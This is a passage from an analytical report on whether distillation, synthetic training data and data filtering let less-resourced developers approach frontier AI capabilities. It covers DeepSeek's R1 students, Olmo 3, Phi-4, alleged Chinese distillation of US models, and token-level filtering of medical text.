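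A better teacher therefore lowers L_T but raises g. For a fixed student, improving the teacher helps at first but eventually makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best choice of teacher changes with the student's training budget, so the gap doesn't depend only on parameter counts. A developer with a small student and little compute can't assume that the strongest available model will be the best teacher.

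With the teacher's compute included, the full cost of distillation is

FLOP ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

These terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student's text, and training the teacher on D_T tokens. For example, a student might have 7 billion parameters and train on a trillion tokens, with a teacher that has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and producing the teacher's probabilities would take 1.4 × 10^23. Training the teacher would have taken 6.3 × 10^24, about 35 times the other two combined.

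If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, and with enough tokens it does better. If the developer must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues say this is expected, because otherwise training a teacher first would work better than training directly for the same goal with the same compute. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if it has other uses or will be used to train many students.

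So distillation lets a developer copy an ability with less compute, but only if the developer has access to a teacher model that already has it. These experiments measured only how well student models predict web text, and the teachers had no post-training, so the results don't give a compute multiplier for a skill like programming.

Some older results suggest the saving can be large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. But BERT was a small model for classifying and analysing text, so this is weak evidence on whether distillation can preserve a modern model's many abilities.

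### What DeepSeek's small reasoning models cost

The best-known test on modern models came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. It then fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama families on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

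The table compares the Qwen students with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. AIME is a US school mathematics competition, MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
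| 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but much lower on GPQA and about half as high on a programming test. Going from 32 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered scores by less than two points on MATH-500 but by 13 points on GPQA. The training examples were skewed the same way, with about 395,000 covering mathematics, 211,000 programming, and only 10,000 science and engineering. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so their scores are not due to R1's examples alone.

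The fine-tuning was very cheap. DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. One pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes, so training took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which would cost $3,500 to $5,300 in rented H100 time at November 2026 prices. Creating the examples took about 5,000 GPU-hours, several times as many as training the student on them.

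The base model was another matter. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 18 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | DeepSeek |
| Pretraining its base model | 3.5 × 10^24 | Alibaba |
| Training the teacher, R1 | 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek |

The figure for R1 is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model, and the base model and the teacher each took more than a small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The R1 students are therefore strong evidence about what someone can do with released models, but weak evidence about training from scratch.

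The smaller student models are closer to a test of that. If Alibaba used the same 18 trillion tokens for its 7-billion-parameter model, pretraining took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the extra mathematics training. A small developer could afford that run and then fine-tune the model on R1's outputs. If the developer could match Alibaba's data and engineering, the result would do much better than GPT-4o on mathematics and about as well on science questions.

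DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn the same skills without a teacher, by running reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the student trained on R1's text. In earlier attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model, the answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate on AIME. Reinforcement learning only strengthens approaches that a model already tries occasionally, and a weak model rarely finds a good solution to a hard problem on its own. A teacher can supply those solutions for it to learn from.

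### What has changed since R1

Newer small reasoning models combine teacher-written text with reinforcement learning. The most fully documented is Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and code as well as the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter version trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly a small developer's limit. The team then fine-tuned it on machine-written reasoning, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning.

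The table gives the team's own test results for Olmo 3.1 Think (the final version), the R1 student of the same size, and Alibaba's later Qwen 3.

| Test | R1 student, 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | Qwen 3, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 70.3 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 61.8 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

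Olmo's base model took about a third as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-32B, the R1 student's base model. Olmo still did better than the R1 student on mathematics and programming, but slightly worse on science and general knowledge. The knowledge gap existed before post-training. Olmo's base model scored 53.8 on a test of medical exam questions, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 68.4.

Ettinger and colleagues stress that Olmo came close to Qwen 3 with about a sixth as many tokens. That ratio overstates the saving for two reasons. Olmo scored about ten points lower on GPQA, so the two models aren't equal. Qwen 3 must also have trained on about 34 trillion tokens, or more than 1,000 per parameter, and the last several trillion probably added little. Even a developer using ordinary data could have stopped much earlier and lost less performance than the ratio suggests.

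The whole process took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. The team prices this at $2.75 million, based on $2 per GPU-hour. At the November 2026 rate, it would be about $4.1 million. That is nearly twice the formula's estimate for a run of this size, because crashes, repeated trials and testing also use chip time. The team later ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips to produce version 3.1. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than sixty times what the R1 student's fine-tuning would take on the same chips.

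Research in 2026 has concentrated on a method called on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own attempts and the teacher model supplies its probabilities for each token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which training on perfect solutions wouldn't do. It isn't yet clear how much compute this saves. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares training objectives at equal values of a statistical distance, not at equal compute, because different objectives can use different amounts of compute to cover the same distance.

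### Making training data without a stronger teacher

A developer can also use a model to produce training data that is better than the model's own unaided work. This matters for training from scratch because it doesn't depend on another company's stronger model. The extra information usually comes from human text or automatic checks.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites human text, such as a web page, as a clear explanation, a dialogue or a set of exercises. The facts come from the page, so the rewriting model doesn't need to know them already. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why rephrasing helps. First, a model that has seen a fact only in the style of a web forum is less likely to produce it in a conversation with a user. Second, people often write things in an order that is hard to learn from. For example, a human solution to a mathematics problem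 may begin with the answer, which no reader could predict at that point. A rewritten solution can order the steps so that each follows from the previous ones.

Developers who generate problems with checkable answers rely on a program to catch errors the model would miss. The program can run code against tests or compare a number with a known solution. When nobody knew the right answer, Abdin and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and used the most common answer. They dropped questions as too easy if every answer agreed, and as too hard or too vague if the answers were completely inconsistent.

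DeepSeek took this furthest with R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek's own base model and learned to reason without any worked examples. During training, it made 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules checked the answers. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about $200,000 at $2 an hour. All the post-training for R1, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000. At the same hourly rate, the underlying model cost $5.6 million, so post-training was about 5% of the total, well below the 20% that the European Commission's research centre reported for R1. A small developer could afford this much reinforcement learning but couldn't afford to train the base model it depends on.

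Practice environments extend the idea to longer tasks. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a folder of faulty code with tests that the repaired program must pass. During training, the model works through the task using the environment's tools and is rewarded for succeeding. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, used models to generate entire environments, including the tools, tasks and marking criteria.

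All these methods work best where checking is easy, as with code, which a program can test by running it. They work less well for laboratory procedures, because a program can't test whether one would succeed.

### What Phi-4 gained and lost

Microsoft's Phi models are the longest-running attempt to train mainly on machine-written text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes how phi-1.5's developers generated about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" material from 20,000 chosen topics. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which required about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the run took 21 days on 1,920 H100s, which would cost about $2.9 million at November 2026 prices.

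Phi-4 is therefore a small developer's model in terms of compute. But it also had a strong teacher model, GPT-4o. Generating the synthetic data took roughly a quarter as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI. Synthetic text made up 40% of the training mix and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was code, filtered web pages, and books and papers.

Phi-4 beat its teacher on GPQA (56.1 to 50.6) and on a test of competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6). It also did well on mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after the team had collected its data, so tuning to known tests doesn't seem to explain these results. A student can beat its teacher because the developer selects and checks the teacher's outputs and devotes most of the training to a few skills.

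On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Some of that gap may come from later training that discouraged guessing, but the Phi-4 team's experiments on the data mix suggest a real loss of knowledge.

In one set of experiments, Abdin and colleagues trained models on a trillion tokens each. They kept a quarter of the training mix fixed and varied how much of the rest was synthetic text, filtered web pages and rewritten web pages. Compared with the final Phi-4 mix, using only synthetic text for the variable part raised the mathematics score by 4.0 points but lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 3.0 points. Using both synthetic text and filtered web pages lowered the mathematics score by 0.7 points and raised the TriviaQA score by 6.9 points.

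The team also trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web pages and compared them with the previous Phi model. The one trained only on synthetic text gained 12.1 points on a programming test but lost 14.8 on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the model lost only 7.7 points on TriviaQA. The rewritten pages preserved a good share of the facts that the generated text left out, but far from all of them.

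A few hundred thousand good examples can teach a model a way of working through problems, because the same steps recur in many problems. Learning one obscure fact helps with almost no others, so the model has to read each one, usually more than once. Synthetic data and distillation are good for teaching methods, but there is no obvious shortcut for teaching obscure facts. A developer could make up for some of the missing knowledge by giving the model a search engine or a collection of documents, if the facts are written down somewhere.

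### When model-written text makes a model worse

If developers train each new model only on text from the previous one, the models lose rare knowledge and their output becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse.

Suppose three documents in a training set mention an obscure fact, and a model learns exactly how common each fact is. The developer then has that model write a new training set of the same size. On average three documents will mention the fact, but the chance that none will is e^(−3), or about 5%. If none do, the fact is missing from the next model's training data, and no later model can recover it. The count also drifts from one generation to the next, and a fact that falls to one document is easily lost. After ten generations, about 60% of such facts have disappeared. Real models do worse, since they make errors and tend to favour common phrasings.

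The calculation assumes that the developer replaces the original text. If the human-written documents stay in the mix, every generation of the model is trained on the fact again. Automatic checks also help, by removing errors before the next model is trained on them. Abdin and colleagues found that even minor errors in the source text could badly damage the synthetic documents they made from it. A small developer runs little risk of model collapse if they distil once from a good teacher and start from a base model trained on ordinary text.

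Repeating synthetic text does less harm than one might expect, but it isn't always safe. The Phi-4 run went through its synthetic data almost 14 times, and the purely synthetic 13-billion-parameter model went through its sources more than 20 times and kept improving. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that distillation improved question answering under both training recipes tested, while mathematics and programming changed only slightly. But distillation lowered question-answering performance when the student models reused the same material heavily or were given a different kind of question-answering test.

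### How much does distillation save across many abilities?

Epoch AI has made the most direct attempt to estimate these savings. It concludes in an essay that distillation can probably bring a company close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less, and that the savings on narrow abilities can be far larger. Epoch AI rightly calls its evidence patchy.

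Some of the evidence comes from the R1 students, models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text written by R1. (The essay mistakenly describes them as having matched R1's token probabilities.) Epoch AI estimates that they needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. The reduction was much larger in mathematics, which made up nearly half of R1's examples. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, which the examples hardly covered.

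For broader abilities, Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's sixfold saving in tokens as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, since distillation was only part of what the Olmo team did. Epoch AI also describes Olmo as outperforming the best open models of its size, which is more generous than the Olmo team's own description. The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but casual users may not notice a loss of expert knowledge, and the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of recall. Using fewer tokens or parameters also doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor.

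The saving still seems to be several-fold for broad abilities and, if anything, smaller for knowledge. The size of the student model sets another limit. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities, and scores in the R1 table already fall steeply below 14 billion parameters.

Scores on familiar tests may also overstate what distilled models can do. In the Olmo team's results, the model distilled from R1 scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME but only 56.3 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. The 2025 exam may have been harder for models in general, since Qwen 3 also dropped by ten points. But a model trained on hundreds of thousands of competition problems is likely to score highest on problems of the same kind.

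Reinforcement learning is harder to avoid than it was in early 2025. A student model can learn a teacher's way of reasoning about mathematics problems from text alone, but to carry out long tasks with software tools, it generally needs to practice, making its own mistakes and recovering from them. Epoch AI expects companies with less compute to need their own environments for this practice, even if they also copy from others.

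These estimates have different consequences for a small developer. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A sixfold saving lowers the requirement to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still 17 times a small developer's limit. A hundredfold saving lowers it to 10^24, which is the limit itself. Distillation could therefore let small developers train a model with a dangerous ability if that ability resembles competition mathematics, where a modest number of examples teaches a reusable method. It probably couldn't if the ability depends on wide and obscure knowledge.

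The developer also needs a teacher that has the ability and will demonstrate it. If the teacher is open-weight, distillation adds little danger, because anyone can already download and run the teacher. The student's main advantage is that it is cheaper to run. If the teacher is closed, its owner can refuse dangerous requests, watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, or sell its strongest models only to selected customers. These safeguards are imperfect, and Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on its models' outputs. The safeguards also protect specific dangerous knowledge better than general skill. A company can refuse to answer questions about weapons, but it can't stop customers from seeing how its model reasons about chemistry homework or repairs a program, because that is what they pay for.

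## What do the Chinese laboratories show about catching up with less compute?

China's leading AI companies are the largest real-world test of whether better data and methods can make up for missing compute. They have stayed within months of the US frontier with roughly a tenth of the compute, and US officials say they did it mainly by training on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. But these companies, which include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, have far more compute than a small developer. Even DeepSeek's R1, famous for its low cost, took about four times a small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The companies' record suggests that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would close much of the gap for a company ten times behind the frontier but little of it for a developer several hundred times behind.

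### How large is the compute gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Alibaba is much richer than MiniMax or Zhipu, but according to the think tank Brookings, it plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Single training runs show a similar gap. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that training o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from a few months before R1, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is ten times its estimate for R1.

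The best recent evidence on hardware comes from satellite images of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the buildings, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips would fill the space. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is still among the largest in China, and Cottier and Bye found only two other sites there likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects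 that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The gap in chip production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. These figures overstate the disadvantage of Chinese AI companies, because they also use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects the companies to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts total US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's.

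| What is compared | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute spending, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Zhipu combined | Over 10 | Epoch AI |
| AI investment per year | Microsoft, $80 billion | Alibaba, about $18 billion | 4.5 | Brookings |
| Training compute, early reasoning models | o1, 4 × 10^25 FLOP (a guess) | R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 | Epoch AI |
| Large data centres | Colossus 2 | Horinger | 14 | Cottier and Bye |
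| National compute capacity | All | All | 7 | Hoover Institution |
| Output of computing power | Nvidia | Huawei | 25 | Somala and Bye |
| Output of advanced chips, 2026 | All | Huawei | 43 to 111 | Feith |

A leading American company has roughly ten times as much compute as a leading Chinese one. The gap between a Chinese company and a small developer is also very large. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier for an H100, Horinger could complete a small developer's 10^24 FLOP run in about nine hours. One company may not have the whole site to itself, and Huawei's chips are harder to program. But the site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, while a run of that size costs about $2 million.

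### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is a good source on the number of exchanges because it can count the queries it receives. It is a weaker source on how much the Chinese models gained, because it can't see how the laboratories used the answers. It also has a stake in the matter, since in a paper on US-China competition in 2028 it urges policymakers to tighten controls on the compute available to Chinese laboratories and to disrupt their distillation.

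The US government made a broader accusation in September 2026. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and say it greatly shortened development and cut its cost.

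The agencies also describe what each company wanted. DeepSeek sought reasoning, legal work, writing and the use of software tools. Moonshot wanted software engineering and mathematics, and allegedly used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax collected step-by-step reasoning and programming work, StepFun wanted coding and agent skills, and Alibaba wanted software engineering and customer-service dialogue. These are mostly ways of working, which distillation teaches well, and few depend on the obscure facts that Phi-4 failed to pick up from its teacher.

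The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the US House science committee, pointed out that it excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final pretraining run of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. The figure covers only that run, which took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, priced at $2 each. Anyone trying to repeat the work without DeepSeek's published results would have to pay for many of those experiments again.

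### How China and people in the industry reply

Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science. Chinese officials had been less absolute in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) gives a US official's account of a July meeting in Chengdu where US officials raised the subject. According to that account, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

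The same official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures that would settle the matter.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into routine industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and trained Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former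 Alibaba engineer said the attraction was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it as often as it likes.

The documents show that the practice is common, but they are weaker evidence about why China's best models are good, because many of the projects had more modest aims. The government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough to use throughout manufacturing, which calls for small, specialised models. One of the projects, published in February 2026 by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, still used GPT-4o as the teacher. That model was almost two years old, and copying it would not produce a 2026 frontier model.

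### Is distillation really the core?

The agencies infer how important distillation is from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the companies value the outputs of American models, but not of how well their own models would perform without those outputs. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later models.

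DeepSeek's R1-Zero also counts against the strongest version of the claim, because it learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero didn't need an American model to demonstrate reasoning. Other companies' models could still have helped at an earlier stage, since the base model's pretraining text may have included a lot of their output.

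Token counts give a better idea of what distillation could have contributed. The researcher Nathan Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange, so MiniMax's 10 million exchanges would have yielded

10^7 × 10^4 = 10^11 tokens

or 100 billion. The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" sounds more like a thousand tokens each, which would make it 10 billion. DeepSeek needed only 4.3 billion tokens to train its R1 students, so MiniMax would have had between two and twenty-three times as much. Either amount is plenty for post-training. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve it, and Epoch AI agrees.

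Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, and 100 billion is under 0.6% of that. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass through 100 billion tokens takes 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, while pretraining takes 3.5 × 10^24. So a company that took everything Anthropic alleges was taken would still have had to collect trillions of tokens elsewhere and run nearly all of its training on its own chips.

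The word "core" could fairly describe how some of these companies do post-training, which has a large effect on how useful a model is, but it doesn't fit well with how they build models as a whole.

Comparing R1 with o1 gives a rough upper limit on how much compute distillation could have saved DeepSeek. R1 used about a tenth of o1's estimated training compute, but some of that saving came from starting later. GPT-4o, which Epoch AI assumes was o1's base model, came out in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 followed in December. If software progress reduces the compute needed threefold a year, those seven months reduced it by a factor of 1.9. If the rate is tenfold a year, they reduced it by a factor of 3.8. That leaves a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 for everything else, including DeepSeek's own inventions, any distillation, and errors in the guess about o1.

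### Which routes help the poorer side more?

Companies with less compute can catch up by inventing better methods faster, copying other companies' ideas, or training on frontier models' outputs. Epoch AI asks whether each method helps them more than it helps rivals with more compute. If both sides gain equally, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute remains just as far behind.

**Inventing faster.** A shortage of chips pushes companies to use them well. DeepSeek developed a simpler method of reinforcement learning and a form of attention that needs less memory. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to the others. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run wastes less money. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of attention calculations by a factor of ten.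 That doesn't imply a tenfold cut in training compute, because attention is only one part of a model's work and dominates only when the text is very long. The saving therefore matters most for running models on long documents and long tasks.

Inventing new methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at larger scales. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. American companies can run more experiments, and they pay more to the people who design them. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It concludes that relying on new methods may well favour the richer side. The history supports this, since Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

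**Copying ideas.** Ideas spread through published papers, gossip and researchers changing jobs. Even learning that an approach works helps other developers, because they can avoid pursuing ones that don't. Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1's release. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. Its version scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the training compute.

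But companies with plenty of compute copy too. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which, if true, is faster than any compute-poor company managed. Chinese companies publish many of their methods and models, so Americans can use them freely. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. A follower that learns of a new method also still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps advancing during that time.

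Copying probably helps the developer with less compute somewhat more, because the leader runs most of the failed experiments and a follower can skip them. But this seems unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in R&D by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by only 2–3%. Market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that copying can replace most of a company's own research.

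**Using frontier outputs.** Distillation favours poorer developers far more clearly, because the company with the best model has no better model to learn from. Leading companies may also train on their followers' outputs. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data, based partly on unusual words and phrases that different models share, but it isn't sure how much weight such evidence deserves. In any case, a leader gains less from a weaker model than a follower gains from a stronger one.

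The several-fold gain that Epoch AI estimates for broad abilities would close much of a tenfold compute gap, but not all of it. The rest should appear as a lag, and the Chinese laboratories do lag. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI thinks this lead has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too, although Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the capability gap may be widening.

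A crackdown on distillation could provide a better test. If distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, they should fall further behind once American companies detect and block more of it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, but lists chip controls as well as the crackdown among the causes. Washington announced further chip restrictions in November 2026. Because both are changing at once, we couldn't tell from a wider gap which mattered more.

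### Would this work with much less compute?

Suppose the largest frontier training run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a company with a tenth of the compute can use 5 × 10^25, and a small developer can use 10^24. If distillation cuts the compute needed to match the frontier model by a factor of five, to 10^26 FLOP, the small developer still falls short by a factor of 100. The company falls short by a factor of two, which it can make up with good engineering and a few months' wait.

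Assuming the same factor of five for both probably favours the small developer. Distilled models lose abilities as they shrink, and 10^24 FLOP trains a much smaller model than 5 × 10^25 does. The Chinese companies also rely on resources that a small developer lacks, such as large programmes of experiments and infrastructure for reinforcement learning on long tasks. A small developer has enough compute for the training itself, since one pass through 100 billion tokens of a teacher's outputs takes only 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model, less than half a percent of the developer's limit. But the quality of the base model limits what those tokens can add.

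For narrow skills, the Chinese case is more encouraging for small developers. The companies allegedly targeted programming, mathematics and agent work, where a fixed set of examples can teach a model a great deal. Osmonbekov quotes Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, as saying that Chinese models handle around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American models. The cost comparison covers only running the models, which large companies trained. Still, Kanitkar's estimate suggests that a developer can do a lot of useful work without matching the frontier.

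The Chinese companies may matter most to small developers as suppliers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others release open-weight models that cost millions of dollars to train and draw on research that cost far more. If a company with fifty times a small developer's compute has already caught up and published the result, the small developer doesn't have to repeat the work. How soon small developers get a new ability then depends heavily on what those companies choose to release, and Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024.

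## How far does training data decide what a model can do in dangerous biology?

Training text largely decides which biological facts a model knows, and extra compute does little to make up for missing text. In an experiment published in early 2026, models trained without medical text did as badly on medicine as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. But knowledge is only part of a dangerous capability. A model that lacks a fact can still use it when a user supplies it. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who had the best models of mid-2025 were no more likely to finish a set of virology tasks than novices who had only the internet. Specialist data can therefore limit a small developer more than compute does, and a model that does well on biology tests may still give little help with laboratory work.

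### Why researchers take text away

Researchers can estimate how much text about biological weapons improves a model by removing that text from the training data. The more obvious test is to add such text and measure the improvement, but few researchers want to do that. Removing it is safer and provides similar evidence.

Researchers train one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with one subject removed. If the second model scores no higher on tests of that subject than an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the compute, then including the text improves performance on that subject at least as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

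In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to try to remove medicine while keeping the rest of biology, which is difficult because the two subjects share so much vocabulary. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous biology because their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so removing dangerous text would have made no measurable difference.

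They compared two kinds of filter. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier marks as medical. Token filtering keeps the page but hides its medical words and phrases from training, so a biography that mentions surgery would lose only that passage. Their document classifier marked 18% of the corpus as medical, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, and 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still lets a lot of medical text through.

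Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample of text using an existing model's internal features, some of which respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on that sample and used it to label the whole corpus. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the new model's input but it wasn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

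The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, replacing medical tokens made learning medicine more than 7,000 times slower, while document filtering made it about 30 times slower. After further training on multiple-choice questions, the largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When asked how to tell a cold from another illness, one of them, which had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one, described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

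### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

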